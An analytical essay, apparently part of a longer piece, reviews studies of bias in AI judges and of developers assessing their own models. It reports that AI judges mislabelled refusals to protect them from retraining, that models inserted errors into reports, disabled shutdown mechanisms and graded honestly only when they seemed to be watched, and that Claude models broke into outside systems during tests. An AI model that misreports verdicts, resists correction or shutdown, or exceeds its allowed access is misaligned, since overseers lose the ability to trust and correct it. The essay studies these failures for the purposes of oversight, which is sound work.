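Self-preference bias is an LLM judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good or better ones from other sources. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models comparing summaries of news articles favoured their own, and that this tendency was correlated with the ability to recognise their own summaries.

Early studies measured the bias by how often a judge chose its own answer, which is misleading if its answers are better. For example, a strong model may be right to choose its own answer over a much weaker model's 95 times out of 100.

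Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to correct for differences in answer quality. They asked a panel of three outside models which answer was better, and called the majority's choices "gold judgments". They measured a judge's bias as the share of comparisons it awards to its own answers minus the share the panel awards to those answers.

In one pairing on 500 questions, the panel judged that Qwen2.5-72B's answers beat those of Llama-3.1-70B 54.5 percent of the time. Qwen's own verdicts put the figure at 52.3 percent, and Llama's put it at 50.0 percent. This suggests that Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Without the panel's figure, each model would seem to lean slightly towards itself.

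With 500 questions, a gap of about two points could easily be chance. The panel is also an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human graders about which answer was better on only 74 of the 100 questions checked.

Small models had much larger gaps. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) overrated itself by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

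However, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad would get a similar result without favouring itself. Suppose its answers are worse than its opponent's on 90 of 100 questions and better on the other 10, and it votes at random. It will award itself about 45 wins it doesn't deserve and miss about 5 it does, a gap of about 40 points.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a comparison that separates bias from guessing. They took the questions on which a judge had given the worse answer and replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge votes for the bad answers just as often when the third model wrote them, the cause is poor judgement rather than self-preference.

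This removed the whole effect for the smallest Qwen model, which voted for its own worse answers 49.8 percent of the time and for other models' worse answers about as often. Only about 10 percent of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons and several earlier experiments.

The results behind that average vary widely. On multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62 percent of the time, 19 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. The overall results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only answers from a third model that had made the same error, which suggests that a shared mistake alone doesn't explain the preference.

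Their version of the 2024 experiment on news summaries produced the opposite result. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends partly on its judgments. Even so, it is a good reason not to cite the 2024 finding as settled.

Chen and colleagues found less bias in large models, while Roytburg and colleagues found that larger models often had more bias left after the correction. Both findings can be true, because a large model seldom gives the worse answer and so has few chances to award itself an undeserved win. When its answer is worse, though, it may favour itself more strongly.

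### Choosing between equally good answers

Yang and colleagues controlled for quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Two outside judges, one from OpenAI and one from Google, gave scores out of 10 to 20 models' answers to 100 questions. Answers to the same question within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. Each model then compared its own answer with an equal one twice, with the order reversed the second time. Yang and colleagues counted how often the model chose its own answer both times.

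As a baseline, they gave the model pairs of equal answers written by two other models, designated one answer in each pair beforehand, and counted how often the model chose it both times. These are five of the 20 results.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the designated answer by another model | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
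| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Only 13 of the 20 models could pick the better answer at least 80 percent of the time when the difference in quality was large. Of those 13, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

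The two outside judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that counted as equal, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't. But human experts' judgments of whether two answers were equal matched the scores in 79.8 percent of cases, in a sample chosen to be difficult.

A harder problem is that a model may favour the style it writes in. Yang and colleagues say their baseline removes preferences for a general style, but any of the other models' answers could be the designated one, so the baseline mostly measures how consistently the judge chooses. If LongCat rated chatty answers highly and also wrote them, it would pick its own answers unusually often, even without recognising them, and the baseline wouldn't correct for that. Chen and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since rewriting both models' answers in the same style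 reduced self-preference.

The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a judge, because the model's own answers get an unfair advantage either way. But it does matter in deciding whether authorship acts like a stake. A human with a stake usually leans in a predictable direction, whereas nine of these 20 models leaned against their own work.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

Stakes signalling means telling an LLM judge how its verdict will affect the model it is judging. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested its effect in *Context Over Content*, using 1,520 fixed responses of four kinds: safe and helpful answers, ambiguous ones that left out important warnings, refusals, and openly harmful ones. The prompts came from two collections of safety tests, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general quality test, MT-Bench.

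Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe under four framings, for a planned total of 18,240 judgments. Under the neutral framing, the judge was told only that it was a helpful assistant. The other three framings each added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, models with low safety scores would be permanently shut down, or models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

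Gupta and colleagues expected the threats of retraining and shutdown to make judges more lenient and the promise of deployment to make them stricter, but all three framings seemed to make them more lenient. The paper reports that unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 3.0 points for retraining, 2.6 for shutdown and 3.0 for deployment. Those averages are supposed to cover both safety collections, but the detailed results in the appendix give smaller average falls of about 2.2, 1.3 and 1.2 points.

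The ambiguous responses showed the clearest effect. The table gives the percentage that each judge called unsafe.

| Judge | Collection | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
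| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

The paper highlights the fall from 33.1 to 23.3 percent when DeepSeek-R1 judged under the framing that a high score would lead to deployment. On WildGuard, however, DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter under that framing, and Qwen's verdicts changed little under any framing.

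The statistical evidence for general leniency is weaker than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They reported that 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety collections went towards leniency, but they counted comparisons with no change as lenient. In the appendix, 46 comparisons went towards leniency, 10 showed no change and 16 went towards strictness.

Their test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, although each neutral result is the baseline for three of them. If a judge happened to be unusually strict under the neutral framing, all three comparisons would appear to show leniency.

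The experiment also had no control framing that added a sentence without mentioning a stake, such as a note that the developer would archive the scores. Any extra text about an important safety evaluation might shift borderline verdicts. That would explain why the promise of deployment had much the same effect as the threats, even though it ought to make a careful judge stricter. The results are fair evidence that such text can change verdicts on ambiguous responses, but they don't show that the judges were responding to the consequences.

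DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues reported that none of its 4,560 reasoning traces under the three framings mentioned the consequences, and they took this as evidence that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal the bias. They had searched the traces for keywords, including "production" and "consequence", and found none. It is hard to believe that thousands of traces about dangerous chemicals and other harms never used either word, so the search may have malfunctioned. The appendix also reports only about 3,460 results for this judge under those framings.

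The three judges were openly available models, not leading proprietary ones. The consequences also fell on the model being judged, not the judge, so even a clear effect wouldn't have been evidence of self-interest.

### When the consequences are reversed

A later experiment on stronger models included the control that this one lacked. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used 18 transcripts in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds. In ten it refused to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and in the other eight to support mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

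In the standard version, the prompt said that the developer would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A truthful label would therefore help train away the refusals. In the reversed version, the developer would do this with transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, so a truthful label would protect the refusals. A third version didn't say how anyone would use the labels.

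Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 calls in the standard version, 27.8 percent with no stated consequence and 16.7 percent in the reversed version. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4, 18.9 and 3.3 percent. The standard and reversed prompts are almost word for word the same, so the verdicts depended on the labels' stated consequences and not just on the extra text.

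The consequence often came up in the reasoning, too. In one case, Mythos Preview acknowledged that the literal answer was "non-compliant", observed that this label would mean "teaching future models not to behave this way", and answered "compliant". Lynch and colleagues saw only summaries of the reasoning, and a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, but here it is consistent with the experiment's results.

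The effect also appeared in longer tasks. Lynch and colleagues had models test another model over a whole conversation and then label its behaviour. When a truthful label would have trained away the refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled all 10 conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. When the consequences were reversed, the models gave no wrong labels in 30 runs.

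In the original test, models from other developers had far lower error rates in the standard version, from 1.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4 percent for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show they are fairer judges in general, because the researchers chose transcripts about issues on which Claude models often take a moral position and didn't look equally hard for issues that might sway the others. The judges may also have recognised the scenarios as tests and behaved differently than they would in real use.

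These judges resembled a juror who believes the defendant is guilty but votes to acquit because the sentence seems unjust. In their reasoning, they sometimes described the label as a threat to "future versions of me", which sounds like self-interest, but at other times they objected only to training any AI to obey harmful requests.

The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from loyalty to a related model, because every refusal came from a Claude model. A further test could have Claude judges rule on the same refusals from another developer's model, with labels that would train only that developer's models. If the judges protected those refusals just as often, loyalty and self-interest would be less likely explanations.

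### Grading a colleague

Other experiments test loyalty more directly. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) told eight models about their past work with another AI agent, then gave them tasks that could lead to its shutdown. In one scenario, the model had to grade the agent from A to C under company guidelines. The agent's results were poor enough to require a C, which would trigger the shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark.

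All eight models sometimes acted to protect the other agent, for example by introducing errors into their reports or disabling the shutdown mechanism. They did this even for agents with a record of being uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 percent. That is the highest rate for any of the behaviours, not an estimate of how often models inflate grades.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention protecting anyone "at all" (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). According to Fortune, some models graded accurately when they seemed to think people were watching and altered the scores when they didn't.

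*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the eight models, found the same pattern in most scenarios. The models favoured the other agent in their evaluations, and more so when the two had worked well together. The size of the effect matched the original study less closely, and the results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points.

The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI, which counts against a specific loyalty to other AI systems. They may have been returning a colleague's cooperation, or avoiding giving a low score that would do serious harm.

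Potter and colleagues also found that models acted to prevent their own shutdown, and did so more when another agent was present. This is closer to self-interest, but a model can try to avoid shutdown in many ways besides changing a verdict. A narrower test would give a judge the same failing answers and the same threat of shutdown each time, and vary only whether the threat applied to the judge, a related model or an unrelated one.

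## Which of these practices work for AI judges and overseers?

Blinding should be easier with LLM judges than with human reviewers, who may already have heard the work presented at a conference. Whoever runs an LLM judge controls everything it reads and can delete the sentence that tells it what its verdict will lead to. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment on refusals, Claude judges gave far fewer wrong labels when the prompt didn't mention the consequence of the verdict. Authorship is harder to hide, because the wording of an answer can reveal who wrote it.

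### Hiding who wrote the answer

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested how much an answer must be disguised to reduce a model's preference for its own work. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. The models then judged pairs of answers in which only one was right. The study focused mainly on cases where a judge had to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one.

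In those cases, judges were much more likely to choose an answer they recognised as their own (the correlation was 0.63). Mahbub and Feng then had an outside model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. After this change, judges recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to choose them when they were wrong. Among four other judges, the share of these cases judged correctly rose by only 3 to 7 percentage points, for example from 26.8 to 33.5 percent for Mistral-Small-24B.

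The result doesn't seem to be due to the new words making the answers worse. The same changes had less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and human annotators who compared 500 answers before and after the changes saw no difference in quality. However, a judge that no longer recognises its own work may also reject some of its right answers. When Mahbub and Feng included both the cases where the judge's own answer was right and those where it was wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had been especially likely to stick with its wrong answers.

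Mahbub and Feng tested a fuller disguise by having each judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own style, so that both answers looked like the judge's work. Self-preference increased, even though the rewriting should have removed any remaining preference based on style.

An AI judge can favour an answer because the style is familiar or because the answer makes the claim the judge would make. Suppose the judge wrote that a character left the village out of fear, and the rival wrote, correctly, that the elders had banished him. After both answers are rewritten in the same style, they differ mainly in their claims, and the judge still rates its own as correct. The rewriting may also have made the rival's explanation less persuasive.

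Style also influences judges on its own. When Mahbub and Feng attached the judge's style of reasoning to the rival's correct option, the three larger models became more willing to choose that option. But disguising an answer can't hide whether it matches what the judge believes, and a judge that ignored its own understanding of the passage would be useless. Much of the bias that remains after blinding is probably honest error, like that of a teacher who marks an exam question after getting it wrong. A reference answer from someone who knows the passage would reduce those errors more than further disguise would.

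### Using a different judge

Recusal for an LLM judge means giving the job to a model that wrote neither answer. Mahbub and Feng recommend this, along with panels that decide by majority vote, but they tested neither. Some of the best evidence comes from the experiment on refusals, in which models from other developers mislabelled Claude's refusals far less often than Claude models did. The gap may be smaller on issues the researchers hadn't chosen with Claude in mind.

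A panel doesn't remove the need for recusal. Suppose three judges compare two equally good answers, and one judge wrote the first answer and always votes for it. If the other two vote at random, the first answer wins 75 percent of the time, which is fairer than letting its author decide alone but still far from even.

Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough either, because developers sometimes train models on text generated by other companies' models. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites research on "preference leakage", in which judges favoured models connected to them through training data. A conflict check that compares only company names would miss such a connection, just as the Supreme Court's software misses shares in a party's competitors.

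Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested how well models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta settled 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model was right about 82 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time, but it was right only 82.9 percent of the time. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

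Shared training data may partly explain this, but all three models also read the same search results, so one missing article could have misled them all. Making the same mistakes is also different from favouring the same side, because a mixed panel can get the same questions wrong as its members and still have no reason to prefer either side.

Judge models can also be trained on one another's assessments. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with several models, without human labels, in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, and it reduced the judges' preference for their own answers. The method is unlikely to correct a bias that the whole group shares, because no judge's assessments would contradict it.

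### Fixing the criteria and the judge in advance

Yang and colleagues tested a form of precommitment on four models that strongly favoured their own answers. The judge had to choose the better of two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that won at least three won overall. A judge that merely liked the style of one answer would therefore have to prefer it on several criteria for it to win.

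This reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average, and the judges could still recognise clearly better answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9 percent. Bias in the other three judges must have fallen by only about 10 to 19 percent on average, depending on how Yang and colleagues calculated the overall figure. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes made it slightly worse.

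Yang and colleagues did not test the method on models that are biased against their own work, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with fixed criteria, the judge must still decide which answer is more "accurate", much as the engineering department that agreed to reward research productivity still had to score it. Criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, leave less room for bias.

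The choice of judge can matter as much as the criteria, and someone who could choose the model after a dispute began could often determine who won. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, had five models rule on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that UMA's token holders had already settled. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 232 of them and a search-enabled version of GPT-4o in only 185, so the two models must have disagreed in at least 47.

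A platform could prevent this by naming the exact model, the prompt, the permitted sources and the deadline for evidence before trading opens. Anyone could then rerun the ruling. But the developer might retire the model before the market closes, so the rules would also have to name a successor. Traders could test the model on hypothetical cases in advance and bet on how it would rule instead of on the event. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kota tested such a commitment with real traders.

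Models are also poor at predicting which rules will lead to disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asked whether each market was one of them. The best model was right 57 percent of the time. A platform therefore couldn't rely on these models to find gaps in the rules before locking them.

### Do the reasons admit what moved the judge?

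*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether LLM judges mention the irrelevant facts that influence them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text had a label for who had written it or when, and the researchers swapped the labels without changing the texts. The table shows how often each judge chose the first text in a pair.

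| Texts | Label on the first | Label on the second | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | Written in 2025 | Written in 1950 | 72% | 58% |
| Answers | Written in 1950 | Written in 2025 | 42% | 42% |
| Stories | By a human | By an LLM | 78% | 83% |
| Stories | By an LLM | By a human | 62% | 61% |

Swapping the dates changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points. Some of the other labels moved verdicts by only 3 to 7 points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 100 pairs. None of the roughly 3,400 justifications across all the conditions mentioned a label. The judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

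The prompt asked for the verdict first and then a brief reason, so writing the reason couldn't have changed the verdict. A brief reason also can't mention everything. The American federal judges in Spamann and Kloehn's experiment also gave their reasons after deciding, and they never mentioned the defendant's character. In the experiment on refusals, by contrast, Claude models often discussed a label's consequences while reasoning towards a verdict, so longer reasoning may reveal more. But an explanation that doesn't mention a stake is poor evidence that the stake had no effect.

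### When the judge can check the facts

Some LLM judges can use tools to open a database, run tests or inspect files that an AI agent has changed, so they don't have to rely on anyone's account of what happened. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false hint could still sway four such judges.

Each judge first decided whether an agent had completed its task. It then judged the same work again with an added note claiming, without evidence, that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note led judges to reverse up to 40 percent of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the agent.

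Judges reversed about one in ten correct verdicts even when the remark came from someone who admitted to only skimming the work. Claims that the agent had failed usually did more damage than claims that it had succeeded. Notes that asserted a fault also influenced the judge much more than notes that asked the judge to check for one. People who refer a ruling for review could therefore reduce bias by describing what to check and leaving out their own conclusion.

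The judges wrongly reversed themselves in different ways. In 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, the model investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. The other two judges more often stopped checking early or made up evidence. Three LLMs, including Opus 4.7, sorted the reversals into these categories, so Opus 4.7 was classifying some of its own mistakes.

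The Claude judges also reversed correct verdicts more often in cases they had investigated for longer. The longer investigation may not have caused these errors, because difficult cases take longer and are easier to get wrong. But the result suggests that telling a judge to investigate more thoroughly may not be enough to prevent them.

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

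| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist demanding evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Written advice based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check for failing verdicts without evidence | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best, even though a warning about self-serving bias had barely helped students. However, Brown and colleagues wrote the one-line warning knowing what kind of hint the judge would receive, and it also made the judge ignore useful corrections.

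Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on who writes the notes. Suppose a judge working alone is right on 80 of 100 tasks, and a note contradicts every verdict. Without the warning, the judge loses about 14 correct verdicts and corrects 6 wrong ones. With it, the judge loses 4 and corrects about 2, so the warning helps. But suppose a good reviewer writes the notes and contradicts all 20 wrong verdicts and only 10 of the right ones. The judge does better without the warning, losing about 2 correct verdicts and correcting 6 wrong ones.

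A developer could avoid this choice by running the judge twice, with and without the note, and having a person review any case where the verdict changes. Brown and colleagues used the same comparison to measure the bias.

### Rerunning the judge

A developer can easily have an LLM judge decide a case again with one fact changed and no memory of its first ruling. No court can do this with a human judge, and it may be the greatest advantage that AI judges have over people. The developer can swap the order of two answers, remove a name or reverse the stated consequences, in real cases as well as in experiments, and check whether the verdict changes.

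Feuer and colleagues turned this into a method with a mathematical guarantee. They reran four judges after changing features that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's formatting, and measured how far the scores typically moved. The method then compresses all the scores towards a central value and adds some random noise. If D is the original set of answers, D′ is the same set after an irrelevant change and M gives the final scores, the guarantee is

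Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

The chance that such a change moves the scores by more than a chosen limit, τ, is at most δ. With τ at 0.5 and δ at 0.01, the new scores correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99.

The guarantee is weaker than the phrase "provably unbiased" in the title suggests, because compressing the scores shrinks real differences along with biased ones. Suppose an irrelevant heading raises one answer's score from 7.4 to 8.0, putting it ahead of a rival at 7.6. If the method moves every score nine-tenths of the way towards 5, the two answers end up with 5.30 and 5.26. The heading now adds 0.06 points instead of 0.6, but the weaker answer still wins. The added noise doesn't fix this, since it is as likely to help one answer as the other. A high correlation with the original ranking may partly mean that the new ranking has kept the original's bias.

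The method is more useful for keeping people from overinterpreting small differences in scores. A simpler way to decide a winner would be to declare a tie whenever an irrelevant change reverses the verdict. Both approaches work only for influences someone has thought to test.

Using copies also has a disadvantage, because a biased model can repeat the same bias in thousands of cases at once, while a biased referee affects only the matches he or she works. Assigning cases at random helps with human judges but achieves nothing if all the judges are copies of one model.

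Penalties are harder to transfer to AI. A model has no savings or career, so nobody can fine it or shame it in the usual sense. Its developer can replace it, or retrain it on rulings that reviewers have marked as wrong. But retraining teaches a model to avoid the errors reviewers notice, and it may still be biased in ways they miss. Penalising the company that chose the judge may work better, since a company can lose money and customers.

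### Can AI replace interested people?

An LLM has no bets of its own, so it could in principle replace the token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes. Wen and colleagues had LLMs search the web and rule on each case three times, then used the majority answer.

| Model | Agreed with UMA | Gave the same answer all three times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
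| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o with built-in search | 71.43% | 86.10% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA, not correctness. UMA's voters wrongly decided that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal, and a model that gave the same answer would have been marked correct. The models may also have known UMA's answer. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before the vote but didn't block later web pages, some of which would have reported the result. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often UMA chose No, so it is unclear how well a program that always answered No would have done.

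A better test would compare LLMs with UMA voters who had bets on the outcome and voters who didn't. It would use old disputes whose facts later became clear, and give the LLMs an archive of the web from before each vote.

Kota's study controlled the evidence more strictly by filtering search results by date. Its answer key was Kalshi's own rulings, so it too treats the decisions of an institution with a reputation to protect as the truth. A vote weighted by the models' confidence matched Kalshi's rulings 93 percent of the time on sports, 66 percent on cryptocurrency and 58 percent on questions about companies.

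Kota also let the models debate. Each one read the other two models' answers and arguments and could then change its own answer. Accuracy fell to about 76 percent, lower than any of the models scored alone. On questions that both systems answered, independent voting was right and debate wrong 117 times, while the reverse happened 37 times. Kota attributes this to confident models with wrong answers, which led the others to abandon right ones. These results suggest that a panel of AI judges should vote before its members see one another's opinions.

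Disagreement between models can show which questions need a person. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47 percent of the questions, and they were right on 97.87 percent of those. On the rest, the vote must have been right only about 70 percent of the time. A platform could settle the high-confidence questions automatically and pay people with no bets on the outcome to decide the others. The automatic part should be cheap, since Kota reports that UMA's own AI resolver, OOTruthBot, costs roughly half a cent per question, with about 90 percent accuracy.

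If an AI replaced the voters, the platform would still have a stake in the outcome, and it would choose the model, write the prompt and decide when to overrule the answer. Polymarket's note in the bitcoin dispute could have steered an AI resolver as easily as it steered UMA's voters.

In 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes. The system drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it is final. The review should catch obvious mistakes, and the prospect of another appointment from either side doesn't influence the system. But the human arbitrator reads a finished argument for one party before forming a view, so it would be safer if they wrote down a provisional decision first.

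### Developers who judge their own models

AI developers often have to decide whether their own models are safe enough to use or sell. They have money and reputation at stake, but they also know the models best, so strict recusal would lose much of the relevant knowledge. Some developers therefore write their own assessment and let an outsider review it.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) later reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of AI automating research and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR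 also published a second review that took account of Anthropic's planned changes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the report's main safety argument, which is about Claude models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the same argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

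Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A conclusion that depends on limited abilities becomes less reliable as the models improve.

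Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have removed any part of their review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Still, reviewers who know a developer can block their review may soften their criticism. METR also depends on developers for access, which gives it a stake similar to that of an arbitrator who hopes to be appointed again.

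Anthropic has since given METR more access. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that in October six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

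Anthropic could still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Because METR could disclose this, readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning against the redacted evidence. A second outside reviewer with the same access could do so without revealing the evidence to competitors.

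Preparing for an outside review can also expose problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. While gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

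Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is a weak test of the search, because a method that catches 80 percent of incidents would find all four about 41 percent of the time. The reviewing model also belonged to the same family as the models under investigation. Anthropic could test the search more thoroughly by having METR hide a few dozen invented incidents among the records, then comparing how many Claude and another developer's model each found.
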